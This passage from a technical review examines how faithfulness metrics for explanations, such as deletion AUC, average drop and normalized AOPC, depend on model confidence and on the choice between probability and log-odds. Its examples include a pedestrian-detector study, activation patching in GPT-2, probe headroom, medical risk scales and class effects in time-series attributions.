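Florez-Zela measured the coupling directly in YOLOv8s, an object detector, on the PIE and JAAD driving video datasets. He sampled every tenth frame in which a pedestrian appeared. He then drew 300 detections per dataset that matched a real pedestrian, with 100 from each third of the confidence range. He fixed the boundaries of the thirds before computing any explanation, so the explanations couldn't influence the grouping.

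He cropped the picture around each pedestrian to about three times the height and width of the detector's box. During removal, he tracked the detector's confidence multiplied by the overlap between its current box and the original one, with a score of zero if it no longer found a person. So f0 differs somewhat from the full-frame confidence used to define the groups. In PIE, detections in the lowest third had a full-frame confidence below 0.284, but their mean f0 on the crop was 0.338.

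Florez-Zela explained each detection with two methods. D-RISE covers random parts of the crop and records how the score changes. He used 2,000 masks and repeated the process with five random seeds. EigenCAM takes the main pattern of activity in a late layer of the detector, needs only one run, and doesn't target a particular object class. He then blacked out the most important pixels in 25 steps. The largest share removed is half of the crop according to his text, but 30% according to his list of settings. The deletion AUC depends on that share, which is another reason to read his figures as comparisons rather than absolute values.

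Deletion AUC rose with f0, the score at the moment of explanation, in almost every case examined. For D-RISE, the rank correlation between the two was 0.70 in PIE, 0.82 in JAAD and 0.76 over all 600 detections. It was about as strong within the lowest third of confidence, at 0.73 in PIE and 0.80 in JAAD. Full-frame confidence had essentially no correlation with deletion AUC in that third, so the relevant score was f0.

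EigenCAM had an overall correlation of 0.74, which reached 0.92 in one low-confidence group. It also scored much worse than D-RISE on deletion AUC, with a mean of 0.350 against 0.112 on the same detections. This comparison is fair because both methods started from the same f0 on each detection. Since the correlation was similar for a good method and a poor one, it most likely comes from the metric.

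Florez-Zela published the mean deletion AUC and mean f0 for each group under D-RISE. The last two columns below are calculated from those means and do not appear in his paper.

| Group | Mean f0 | Deletion AUC | Average drop | Deletion AUC ÷ f0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE, low confidence | 0.338 | 0.083 | 0.255 | 0.246 |
| PIE, middle | 0.577 | 0.125 | 0.452 | 0.217 |
| PIE, high confidence | 0.742 | 0.200 | 0.542 | 0.270 |
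| JAAD, low confidence | 0.229 | 0.039 | 0.190 | 0.170 |
| JAAD, middle | 0.434 | 0.063 | 0.371 | 0.145 |
| JAAD, high confidence | 0.742 | 0.161 | 0.581 | 0.217 |

In PIE, deletion AUC rises from 0.083 to 0.200 between the lowest- and highest-confidence groups, so the confident detections appear to have worse explanations. But average drop also rises, from 0.255 to 0.542, which makes their explanations appear better. The two metrics disagree in the same way in JAAD. A researcher who computed only one of them could have reported either trend with narrow error bars, depending on which metric they chose.

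Dividing by f0 removes most of the pattern. In PIE, as confidence increases, the share of the score left falls from 0.246 to 0.217, then rises to 0.270. JAAD also shows a fall and then a rise, and in both collections the most confident group keeps the largest share. That might be a small real effect, but we can't tell from ratios of group means without confidence intervals. Florez-Zela declined to interpret the difference between low and high confidence.

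### Comparing inputs with the same starting score

Florez-Zela used f0 mainly to compare the two video collections more fairly. Averaged over the three groups, PIE has a higher deletion AUC than the other collection (0.136 against 0.088), which makes its explanations appear worse, but also a higher average drop (0.416 against 0.381), which makes them appear better. Both values are higher because PIE detections started with a higher f0 on average, 0.552 against 0.468.

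He therefore sorted all detections into five bins by f0 and compared PIE with JAAD inside each bin. The table gives PIE's figure minus JAAD's for D-RISE. The p-values include the Holm adjustment, which raises them to account for multiple tests. The last column is again calculated from the published means.

| f0 | Detections (PIE / JAAD) | Mean f0 (PIE / JAAD) | Gap in deletion AUC (95% interval) | Adjusted p | Gap in average drop |
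|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 30 / 76 | 0.089 / 0.059 | 0.005 (−0.004 to 0.015) | 0.382 | +0.025 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 47 / 40 | 0.304 / 0.317 | 0.034 (0.013 to 0.055) | 0.002 | −0.047 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 69 / 61 | 0.510 / 0.503 | 0.043 (0.023 to 0.063) | 0.002 | −0.036 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 122 / 81 | 0.712 / 0.706 | 0.048 (0.030 to 0.066) | below 0.001 | −0.042 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 32 / 42 | 0.834 / 0.845 | 0.011 (−0.013 to 0.034) | 0.382 | −0.022 |

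In the three central bins, PIE has the higher deletion AUC and the lower average drop, so its explanations are less faithful by both metrics. The gaps are moderate. Within one of these bins, a random PIE detection would have a higher deletion AUC than a random detection from the other collection about 70% of the time. The starting scores are nearly equal, so the two metrics no longer disagree.

The groups are poorly matched in the lowest bin, where mean f0 still differs by 0.030. This is more than the 0.005 gap in deletion AUC, and the flip returns. Matching removes a flip only if the remaining difference in f0 is smaller than the difference in the metric, so a study that matches on f0 should report the remaining f0 difference in each bin.

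For EigenCAM, no bin showed a significant gap after adjustment. This is weak evidence that the collections are alike under that method, because the estimates were too noisy to distinguish a gap like D-RISE's from no gap. In the bin from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, EigenCAM's gap was 0.061, larger than the 0.048 for D-RISE, but its interval ran from 0.002 to 0.120.

The matched results also don't show why PIE and JAAD differ. Two pedestrians with the same f0 may differ in size, lighting or how much of them is hidden, and Florez-Zela had too few detections to separate these factors. Blacking out pixels creates pictures unlike those used to train the detector, which might affect one collection more than the other. The study also covers only one detector, two collections and two explanation methods, and the bins at either end are small. Sampling every tenth frame can include the same pedestrian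 more than once, and Florez-Zela doesn't describe an adjustment for this, so the intervals may be somewhat too narrow.

A more basic limit of matching is that it holds confidence fixed. It can compare two collections, or two classes of object, at equal confidence, but it cannot show whether confident inputs have better explanations than uncertain ones. That requires a metric whose values are comparable across different starting scores.

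### Dividing by the starting score

The simplest candidate is deletion AUC ÷ f0, the share of the starting score left during removal. For each input, this share and the share lost add up to 1. Comparing groups by either share therefore gives the same answer about which has the better explanations, and the trend cannot flip as it does between deletion AUC and average drop.

When f0 is small, a slight change in it can change the share a lot. A detection that starts at 0.80 and has 0.20 left on average gives a share of 0.25, and starting at 0.81 instead would give 0.247. A detection that starts at 0.02 and has 0.005 left also gives 0.25, but starting at 0.01 would double the share to 0.5. Florez-Zela computed this ratio as a check. The gap between PIE and JAAD remained in the three central bins, but the ratio became unstable in the lowest bin, where the detector barely found the pedestrian again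 on the crop.

The order of averaging and dividing also matters. If one detection falls from 0.80 to an average of 0.20 and another falls from 0.02 to an average of 0.015, dividing each average by its starting score gives 0.25 and 0.75, which average 0.50. Dividing the mean deletion AUC by the mean f0 gives 0.26. The ratios for PIE and JAAD above use this second calculation, which is steadier because it gives little weight to weak detections, but therefore mainly describes the strong ones.

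Another fix is to set a fixed minimum for the denominator, which prevents extreme values. *HalluPrism* (2026) does this in one version of its score, which measures how much of a model's confidence remains when the researchers remove the image it is answering a question about. However, all inputs that would fall below the minimum then have the same denominator, so their scores depend on f0 again. These are the least confident inputs, which are often the ones of interest.

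### Using ranks instead of sizes

A rank-based metric ignores the size of the score. Biswas (2026) adopted one in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* after finding the coupling between metric and confidence in detectors of faked images. He was comparing explanations across 20 image generators, some of which the detector handled well and others barely better than chance. Across the generators, the starting score and the detector's AUROC had a correlation of 0.998. His first analysis, based on deletion curves, ranked the generators in the opposite order from every other metric he tried.

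Biswas then divided each image into 64 patches, removed one patch at a time, and recorded how much the "fake" score changed. His new metric was the rank correlation between those changes and the importance the attribution gave each patch. Multiplying all the changes by ten would not affect this metric. On this metric, explanations were more faithful for the generators on which the detector was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.94 between faithfulness and accuracy.

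Using ranks removes the effect of scale but not of noise. If removing any patch barely changes a weak detector's score, the order of the changes is mostly chance, and the rank correlation will be near zero even for a good attribution. The same problem arises when a detector's score stays close to 1 whichever patch is missing. Some of the 0.94 could therefore reflect how clearly the detector's score responds to removing patches at all. The metric also tests whether importance tracks the effect of removing each patch alone, whereas a deletion curve tests what happens as more patches are removed.

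### Rescaling by the attainable range

Edin and colleagues proposed Normalized AOPC because the best attainable average drop differs so much between models and inputs. For each input, they search for the removal order that gives the highest average drop and the one that gives the lowest, then place the attribution's result between them:

normalized score = (average drop − lowest attainable) / (highest attainable − lowest attainable)

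The best order scores 1 and the worst scores 0. (The paper's equation subtracts the highest value in the numerator, but its algorithm subtracts the lowest, as here.) Before rescaling, scores on the paper's two toy models can range from 0.50 to 0.75 when the weight is spread evenly and from 0.35 to 0.90 when it is uneven. The perfect attribution gets the highest possible score on each model, so it scores 1 on both after rescaling.

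Edin and colleagues designed the method for comparing models, but it also works for comparing confidence groups. If doubling f0 doubles every score on the curve, it also doubles the attainable limits, so the factor cancels. Applying the same rescaling to deletion AUC gives exactly 1 minus the normalized average drop, so the two metrics always lead to the same conclusion about a trend. Unlike division by f0, the rescaling also accounts for models that score blank inputs highly, because the limits come from the model's actual behaviour.

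A score normalized between its lowest and highest attainable values can still be unstable. If the model's confidence on an uncertain input falls by about the same amount whatever the order of removal, those two values nearly coincide, and a trivial difference between two attributions may move the score from near 0 to near 1. A study that uses this score to compare confidence groups should therefore also report the width of the attainable range in each group.

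An exhaustive search for the limits tries every possible order, which for 12 words is about 479 million. Edin and colleagues therefore also use a beam search, which builds up orders one removal at a time and keeps only the few most promising at each step. Keeping five orders was enough for stable limits on four of their five sets of longer texts, but the fifth, a collection of news items, needed 1,000. A 100-word input took about a minute on a fast graphics processor, and a 512-token input took about ten minutes. For a picture cut into 64 patches, their formula gives roughly 20,000 runs of the model. That is twice the 10,000 that Florez-Zela's settings for D-RISE required per detection, so the search would be feasible for an audit of a few hundred images, though not with single pixels in place of patches.

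Rescaling often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations. The rank correlation between the model rankings before and after rescaling ranged from 0.25 to 1.0, depending on the texts and the metric. Rankings of explanation methods within one model were more stable, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.99, and Edin and colleagues consider rescaling unnecessary for ranking those methods.

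Even within one model, a raw average gives more weight to confident inputs because their scores can fall further. Suppose the average drop can range from 0 to 0.8 on a confident input and from 0 to 0.2 on an uncertain one.

| | Confident input | Uncertain input | Raw mean | Normalized mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.325 | 0.50 |
| Method B | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.320 | 0.625 |

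Method A has the higher raw mean because it leads by 0.08 on the confident input and trails by 0.07 on the uncertain one. As fractions of the maximum attainable on each input, its lead is 0.10 and its deficit is 0.35, so B has the higher normalized mean. Both averages are valid, but the raw mean gives confident inputs more influence even when the test set has equal numbers of each.

Rescaling cancels any change that shifts or stretches all of an input's scores by the same amount. It doesn't cancel the change from probabilities to log-odds, which stretches some parts of the scale more than others. The same attribution can therefore get different normalized scores depending on whether the tester records probabilities or log-odds.

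## Why probability and log-odds can give different answers

The choice between probabilities and log-odds can determine whether confident and uncertain inputs appear to differ, and sometimes which of two explanation methods scores better.

### One effect on two scales

Suppose removing a feature lowers a model's log-odds by 2 on every input.

| | Log-odds | Probability | Drop in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
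| Confident input | 4 to 2 | 0.982 to 0.881 | 0.101 |
| Uncertain input | 0.5 to −1.5 | 0.622 to 0.182 | 0.440 |

The feature has the same effect in log-odds on the confident and uncertain inputs, but its effect in probability is more than four times as large on the uncertain one. Effects that are equal in probability can also differ in log-odds. A drop of 0.10 in probability lowers the log-odds by about 2.0 when the starting probability is 0.982, but by only 0.4 when it is 0.55.

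A small change in log-odds changes the probability p by p(1−p) times as much, so its effect depends on the starting probability. The multiplier is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Researchers call this flattening near 0 and 1 "saturation." It is a particular problem for gradient-based methods, which measure how fast the output responds to tiny changes. On a very confident input, every part may seem to have almost no influence on the probability. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which scores the internal parts of language models, explains logits instead of probabilities partly for this reason.

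Probability also saturates near 0, so the largest drops occur at intermediate probabilities rather than on the least confident inputs. When log-odds fall by 2, the largest possible drop in probability is 0.462, from a start of 0.731, while the drop from a start of 0.05 is only 0.043. A study with three confidence groups could therefore find the middle group most affected even if the removal lowered log-odds equally on every input.

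Statisticians call an interaction removable if some change of scale makes it disappear. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) gives an example from a study of lung cancer. Compared with people who had neither smoked nor been exposed to asbestos, people exposed to smoking alone had 21.7 times the risk, people exposed to asbestos alone had 10.2 times, and people with both exposures had 43.1 times. The last figure would be about 221 if the two effects multiplied and 30.9 if the extra risks added up. The observed figure was significantly below 221 but not significantly different from 30.9, so the exposures interact on a multiplicative scale but have no clear interaction on an additive one.

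Biological knowledge rarely settles which scale is right, according to Berrington de González and Cox, but in this case the purpose of the study did. The researchers wanted to know whether people exposed to asbestos needed special help to stop smoking. That depended on how many extra cancers smoking caused among them, so the additive scale was the relevant one.

### Rankings that depend on the scale

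Suppose methods A and B each pick the most important features of confident inputs that all start at log-odds of 4. Removing A's features lowers the log-odds by 12 on half of the inputs and has no effect on the rest. Removing B's features lowers the log-odds by 5 on every input. A produces the larger mean drop in log-odds (6 versus 5), but B produces the larger mean drop in probability (0.713 versus 0.491).

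The scales disagree because, when the probability is near zero, even a large fall in log-odds barely changes it. A fall of 12 in log-odds takes the probability from 0.982 to 0.0003, but a fall of 8 would take it to 0.018. The last third of the fall in log-odds therefore adds less than 0.02 to the drop in probability. If A's falls had stopped at 8, its mean would have been 4, and B would have ranked above A on both scales.

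Suppose the test also includes uncertain inputs that start at log-odds of 0.5. On each of these, A lowers the log-odds by 3 and B lowers them by 2.

| | A's lead in mean log-odds fall | A's lead in mean probability drop |
|---|---|---|
| Confident inputs | +1 | −0.222 |
| Uncertain inputs | +1 | +0.107 |

The ranking flips when measured in probability, with B better on confident inputs and A better on uncertain ones, but in log-odds A leads by the same amount in both groups.

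Probability and log-odds give the same ranking of two methods when each method makes one removal from the same input. Both methods start from the same score, so the one with the larger drop leaves the lower score, and converting two probabilities to log-odds never changes which is lower. If A beats B on one photograph and loses on another, both results hold on any scale that keeps scores in the same order. Averages over inputs can rank the methods differently because changing the scale changes how much each input contributes. A deletion AUC is an average over several removals, so even on a single photograph it can favour different methods on different scales.

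A researcher can check whether a ranking depends on the choice of scale by sorting the scores each method leaves from lowest to highest. If A's score is lower than B's at every position, A has the larger average drop on every such scale. If A's score is lower at some positions and higher at others, some scale favours A and another favours B. This happens with the confident inputs above, since A leaves half of them at −8 and half at 4, while B leaves them all at −1.

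Berrington de González and Cox say that a removable interaction rules out a reversal, such as a drug that on average helps men and harms women. Their argument assumes that a treatment shifts every individual by the same amount on some scale. A's effect is uneven, so the reversal in the table is an exception. The guarantee holds when each group has a single risk with the treatment and a single risk without it. In their example, women of normal weight who had used one type of hormone replacement therapy had 1.54 times the risk of endometrial cancer of those who had not. Among obese women, the ratio was 0.67. No change of scale can reverse the direction of either result.

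### Evidence from activation patching

The choice of scale has affected results in activation patching, a technique for finding which internal parts of a language model produce an answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the technique with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". The researcher first runs the model on this prompt and saves its activations, the numbers it computes internally. The researcher then runs the model on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and runs that prompt again with one component's activation replaced by the saved version. If the model now answers "Paris", that component probably carries information about the landmark.

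Two ways to measure the effect are the change in the probability of "Paris" and the change in the logit difference, which is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The logit difference equals the log-odds of "Paris" if those are the only possible answers.

Zhang and Nanda compared the two measures in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, on 145 pairs of factual prompts. They patched the model's MLP layers, which process each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. They divided the total effect at the last token of the subject's name by the total effect at its middle tokens. A ratio above 1 means the last token matters more.

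| How the researchers corrupted the prompt | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped in another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With random noise, probability and log-odds ranked the locations in opposite orders. With a swapped subject, both ranked the last token highest, but it seemed much more important than the other locations only when measured by probability. Earlier researchers had used probability and random noise when they concluded that models retrieve facts at the last token of the subject.

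In a second experiment, probability hid harmful components because it was already close to zero. In a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Previous research had found two attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in the smallest GPT-2 model that make the right name less likely. After Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by swapping a name, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which for a harmful head meant a score below −0.027. When they measured probability, one of the two heads scored −0.022, so they missed it. When they replaced all the names, the probability fell to 0.0005 and they missed both heads. They detected both heads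 each time when they used the logit difference.

Zhang and Nanda recommended the logit difference and generally advised against using probability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give a reason in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and the logit difference is a mostly linear function of that total, but probability is not. A component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

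The logit difference also has a weakness: it can rise even when a patch brings the model no closer to the right answer. After the corruption, the model usually gives the wrong answer a high probability. A patch that merely damages the model makes its output more random, which lowers the wrong answer's logit and raises the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately and computing several metrics. Where metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

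### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The logit difference is now common in patching research. *Beyond Patching* (2026) calls a statistic based on it "canonical". *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several metrics before choosing it, partly because the probabilities fell within a narrow range. *Test, then Route* (2026) uses it alongside a count of changed answers. A changed answer counts only if the two candidate answers still have a combined probability of at least 0.30, as a safeguard against patches that merely damage the model.

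Researchers still use probability. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of why models make mistakes with brackets, scores individual components by changes in probability but whole circuits (groups of components that perform a task together) by logits. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) uses raw probabilities in its removal tests on a dementia detector. According to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), the field has no standard process for recording and comparing such choices, even though small changes in the metric can produce very different attributions that look equally plausible.

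Some studies use both scales. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) examines how a number mentioned in a prompt pulls a model's estimate towards it. It uses probabilities to measure how far the estimate moves and the logit difference to find the components responsible. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, report both scales for the same experiments. They use logits to find components that push an answer down and probabilities to show how an answer compares with the rest of the vocabulary. Probabilities also make it easier to compare models whose logits cover different ranges.

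When effects are small, the scale may matter less. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) tested a fast approximation to activation patching and found that its relative errors in probability and in log-probability differed by at most 0.03%. This is expected because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. But the slope still differs between inputs. The same small change in log-odds moves a probability of 0.5 about 25 times as far as a probability of 0.99, so even small effects can look different in confident and uncertain groups.

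Some interactions remain even on a logit scale. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched an attention head that helps the smallest GPT-2 model choose the right name. Restoring the head's clean activation during a corrupted run improved the model's performance by 2.575, but inserting the corrupted activation during a clean run reduced it by only 0.294. The head's contribution depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Vaidvanathan and colleagues proved that such interactions vanish if everything between the component and the output metric is linear over the relevant range. A logit-based metric avoids the nonlinear conversion to probabilities, but the layers before that conversion are also nonlinear.

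### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Scores can also be hard to compare because their informative range varies. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) examines this problem for probes, which are small classifiers or regressors trained to read information from a model's internal activations. Researchers usually treat a high probe score as evidence that the model represents that information, but the score also depends on the input, which may reveal the answer or contain too little information for any probe to score well.

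Garg therefore compares each probe with two reference points. The floor is the score that simple features of the input can achieve on their own. The ceiling is the best score achievable from the whole input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the probe's share of it is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained small models to estimate an overall effect from the results of several studies. The models weren't given the amount by which the true effect varied between studies, so they had to infer it to weight the studies correctly. Garg then probed the models for the combined precision of the studies, first on data like the training data and then on data in which random sampling error dominated. The table gives the largest model's results as R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for.

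| | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe's score fell by more than a third because the shifted data was less informative. The highest achievable score fell too, and the probe achieved a slightly larger share of the possible gain than before, so the drop doesn't show that the model represented the information less well.

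The same thing could happen when comparing confident and uncertain inputs. Suppose a probe is 94% accurate on confident inputs and 80% accurate on uncertain ones, while a simple word count is 90% and 60% accurate. If the ceiling is 100% in both groups, the probe closes 40% of the gap between the word count and the ceiling on confident inputs, and 50% on uncertain ones. By this measure the probe does better on uncertain inputs, even though its raw accuracy is higher on confident ones.

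Garg also computed floors for four well-known studies of language models and similar networks. One study trained a model on moves in the board game Othello and used a linear probe to read whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was 74% accurate, well above the 46% expected from chance, but a classifier based on who had placed each disc, without any later flips, reached 80%. When the probe instead distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's, it reached 99% against a floor of 81%, which is much better evidence that the model tracks the flips. In another study, probes read users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy, but a classifier given only the text of the conversations reached 92% to 98%. Because the text alone gives nearly the same accuracy, the probes' accuracy is no evidence either way about what the model represents.

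The share of headroom depends on which simple features the researcher uses for the floor, and Garg recommends choosing them before looking at the probe's score. Estimating either the floor or the ceiling too low makes the share too high. Garg could calculate both exactly only in simulations. For the language models, Garg set the ceiling to 1, which can make their shares too low but not too high. Small errors matter most when there is little headroom, just as they do in removal tests when the attainable range is small. Dividing by headroom does not remove saturation, because it stretches the whole scale evenly.

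### Absolute and relative risk

Medical researchers face a similar choice of scale when patients start with different risks. A drug that halves everyone's risk of death has the same relative effect on all patients, but its absolute effect is to save 10 in every 100 patients whose risk was 20% and only 1 in every 100 whose risk was 2%.

*Integrated care in patients with atrial fibrillation* gives an example from a trial of coordinated care for people with an irregular heartbeat. The relative effect on the rate of death did not vary significantly with patients' initial risk (p = 0.90), but the absolute reduction in deaths was 3.3 percentage points in the quarter of patients at lowest risk and 12.0 points in the quarter at highest risk. These results are consistent with a constant relative effect, though they don't prove it, because the estimate for the lowest-risk quarter was imprecise, with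 an interval from −0.4 to 7.0 points. Under usual care, 31.0% of the highest-risk quarter died, so a reduction of 12.0 points is a relative fall of 39%. The same relative fall in the lowest-risk quarter, where 4.6% died under usual care, would be 1.8 points, which is well inside the interval.

For binary outcomes such as death, Hopewell and colleagues ask trial reports to give both absolute and relative effects. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* explains that relative effects are easier to apply to new populations because they are generally more stable across levels of initial risk, but that they can exaggerate the benefit when the outcome is rare. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which only 8% to 20% of trial reports gave both kinds of effect.

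A relative effect can vary between inputs even when the difference in log-odds is the same. In the first example above, removing the feature cut the probability by 10% on the confident input and by 71% on the uncertain one, so the relative scale also shows an interaction. The odds ratio, the medical measure closest to a difference in log-odds, was the same on both inputs. The odds ratio and the relative risk are nearly equal for rare outcomes, but they are far apart when probabilities are near 1, as a confident model's are. Dividing a deletion AUC by f0 gives a relative effect, so it doesn't remove an interaction caused by saturation.

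Patients at moderate risk may also gain most from medical treatment, according to a curved relationship that Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009) derived in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*. The usual assumption of a constant relative risk implies instead that high-risk patients gain most in absolute terms. The curved relationship resembles the pattern in removal tests, where the same fall in log-odds produces the largest drop in probability from a moderately confident start.

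### Choosing a scale for the question

Probability is usually the better scale when the question is about decisions. If a bank rejects applicants whose estimated risk of default exceeds 20%, it will reject an applicant even if removing a feature lowers that risk from 99.9% to 99%, although the log-odds fall by 2.3. *Quantification of Treatment Effect Modification on Both an Additive and Multiplicative Scale* makes a similar argument for absolute risk in medicine, on the grounds that doctors and policymakers want to prevent as many deaths as possible. If the decision depends on actual risks, the model must also be reasonably well calibrated for this argument to hold.

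Log-odds, or the logits themselves, are usually better for questions about mechanism. Epidemiologists rarely know on which scale biological causes combine, but AI researchers know from a neural network's design that it adds up contributions to each logit and converts the totals to probabilities only at the end. A component that contributes the same amount to a logit on every input should therefore get the same score on every input. This argument is strongest for components near the output, since earlier contributions must still pass through nonlinear layers.

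Log-odds can also give too much weight to extreme scores. Scores of 0.0003 and 0.00001 both mean that the model gives its original answer almost no probability, but they differ by 3.4 in log-odds, which is more than the difference between 0.5 and 0.95. A few such inputs can dominate an average. Berrington de González and Cox warn against removing an interaction by adopting a scale that is hard to interpret, and a log-odds average is hard to interpret when it mostly reflects differences between negligible probabilities.

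The choice between methods A and B depends on what the explanation is for. To find which features would change the model's answer on the confident inputs, a researcher should prefer B, because removing the features it identified always brought the probability below 0.5. A might be better for studying how the model builds up its score, because it found much larger contributions where it found any. However, removing A's features had no effect on half of the confident inputs. Neither mean shows this, so researchers should look at the individual results before choosing a method on either scale.

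## Differences between classes and data regions when the right answer is known

When a removal test scores explanations better for one class of inputs than for another, either the attribution method or the test itself may work less well on the second class. Researchers can't tell which from ordinary data, because they have no independent record of what the model relied on. They can get closer to such a record by planting a pattern in artificial data. They then know which part of each input distinguishes the classes and can check whether the attribution finds it.

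In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) found large gaps between classes in benchmark data. They later built artificial datasets to look for the cause.

### The degradation score

Both studies use the degradation score, which compares two removal tests on the same input. In one, the tester removes the most important parts first, and in the other, the least important parts first. The degradation score is the average gap between the scores left at each step:

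degradation score = mean of (score left, least important first − score left, most important first)

On the sheep photograph, removing the most important regions first left scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Removing the least important regions first left 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The gaps are 0.3, 0.3 and 0, and the degradation score is their average, 0.2. A score of zero means that the order made no difference on average, and a negative score means that the regions ranked least important mattered more.

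If a filler lowers the model's score by the same amount wherever the tester puts it, both curves fall together and the degradation score doesn't change. But the degradation score, like deletion AUC and average drop, tends to grow with the model's confidence, so a class may have scores closer to zero just because the model is less confident on it.

### Class gaps in benchmark data

The first study used four public collections of time series (sequences of measurements), two neural networks (ResNet and InceptionTime) and five attribution methods. Four use gradients, and the fifth, Feature Occlusion, measures how the output changes when part of the series is covered. Baer and colleagues sampled 300 series per class and removed up to half of each one in steps of 2%. They replaced the removed values with six kinds of filler, including zeros, random noise and a local average, and then with a range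 of constants from −2 to 2.

They proposed a penalty for uneven results. For two classes it is

adjusted score = overall mean − α × ½ × |class 1 mean − class 0 mean|

where α sets the strength of the penalty and was 1 in their experiments. If one class averages 1 and the other 0, the overall mean is 0.5 and the adjusted score is 0. With two classes of equal size and α at 1, the formula always gives the lower of the two class means, so it amounts to judging a method by its worst group. That also makes it possible to recover both class means from the published figures. The table does this for Feature Occlusion on InceptionTime, with zeros as filler.

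| Collection | Overall mean | Adjusted score (lower class mean) | Higher class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| FordB | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.191 |
| Wafer | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.540 |

In all three collections, nearly all of the overall score comes from one class, so the score depends heavily on the mix of classes. In Wafer's test set, one class makes up 89% of the examples. The overall mean on that natural mix would be about 0.48 if the common class had the higher score, but 0.07 if the rare one did.

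Baer and colleagues also found that the fillers with the best average scores often had the largest class gaps. This is partly arithmetic, because a filler that barely affects the network gives both classes a score near zero, so the gap between them must be small.

These gaps don't necessarily change which attribution method is best. On FordB, when Baer and colleagues used a local average as filler with InceptionTime, three methods scored mostly above zero in class 1 and the other two mostly below. All five stayed close to zero in class 0, so that class provides little information about which method is better. The differences between methods depend on the class, which is an interaction, but the methods' ranking shows no clear crossover.

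Baer and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned to associate some filler values with one class. The results with constants are consistent with this. On the two Ford collections, a constant of 0.5 often gave the best adjusted score, while −1 usually gave a negative score. But another possible explanation is that the attributions were worse for one class, and benchmark data can't rule that out.

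### A planted pattern

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, therefore generated series of 150 time steps. Each was random noise with one pattern added at a random position: a constant shift in level, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. In four datasets, the pattern lasted 60 steps in both classes but was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0. In the other four, it was equally strong in both classes but lasted 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1.

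They trained ResNet and InceptionTime on each of the eight datasets and explained the networks' predictions with three methods: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a blank input) and Feature Occlusion. Both networks were at least 90% accurate on every dataset except the one with pulses of different strength, where InceptionTime's accuracy was 72%.

To score an attribution against the planted pattern, they marked the time steps whose attribution was above a threshold, then gradually lowered the threshold. At each threshold, precision is the share of marked steps that fall inside the pattern, and recall is the share of the pattern that has been marked. If the pattern lasts 30 steps and 15 of the 20 marked steps fall inside it, precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.5. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises the results across all thresholds.

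A random attribution would get an area of about 0.2 when the pattern fills 30 of the 150 steps and 0.4 when it fills 60. Baer and colleagues corrected for this:

normalized area = (area − pattern's share of the series) / (1 − pattern's share of the series)

An area of 0.6 becomes 0.5 for the short pattern and 0.33 for the long one.

The removal test replaced as many steps as the planted pattern contained with either zeros or random noise. Averaged over methods and networks, the attributions matched the pattern better in class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. In five of those six, the two measures were higher for opposite classes. In the sixth, which had level shifts of different length, both were higher for class 0.

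Besides disagreeing about which class has the higher average, the measures were only weakly correlated within each class. Baer and colleagues calculated rank correlations for each input and averaged them by dataset and class. The averages ranged from −0.18 for the weaker sine waves to 0.291 for the longer ones.

### Testing the reversal

The number of steps removed is one possible cause. In the datasets with patterns of different length, Baer and colleagues removed 30 steps from class 0 and 60 from class 1. Suppose that in both classes the model's score drops from 1 to 0 once the 15 most important steps are gone, and that removing the least important steps has no effect. The degradation score would be about 0.5 over 30 steps and 0.75 over 60, even though the attributions were equally good. The uneven count would therefore give class 1 the higher score, but the actual scores mostly favoured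 class 0. The reversal also appeared in three of the four datasets where both classes lost 60 steps, so the count can't be the main explanation.

A second possibility is that the networks used only part of the pattern. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on pictures with relevant objects both in the centre and near the edge. It reached 100% accuracy on its training data while ignoring the objects in the centre. An attribution that correctly left those objects out would score lower for missing part of the planted answer. Baer and colleagues raise the same concern about level shifts, which a network could recognise from the moment of change alone.

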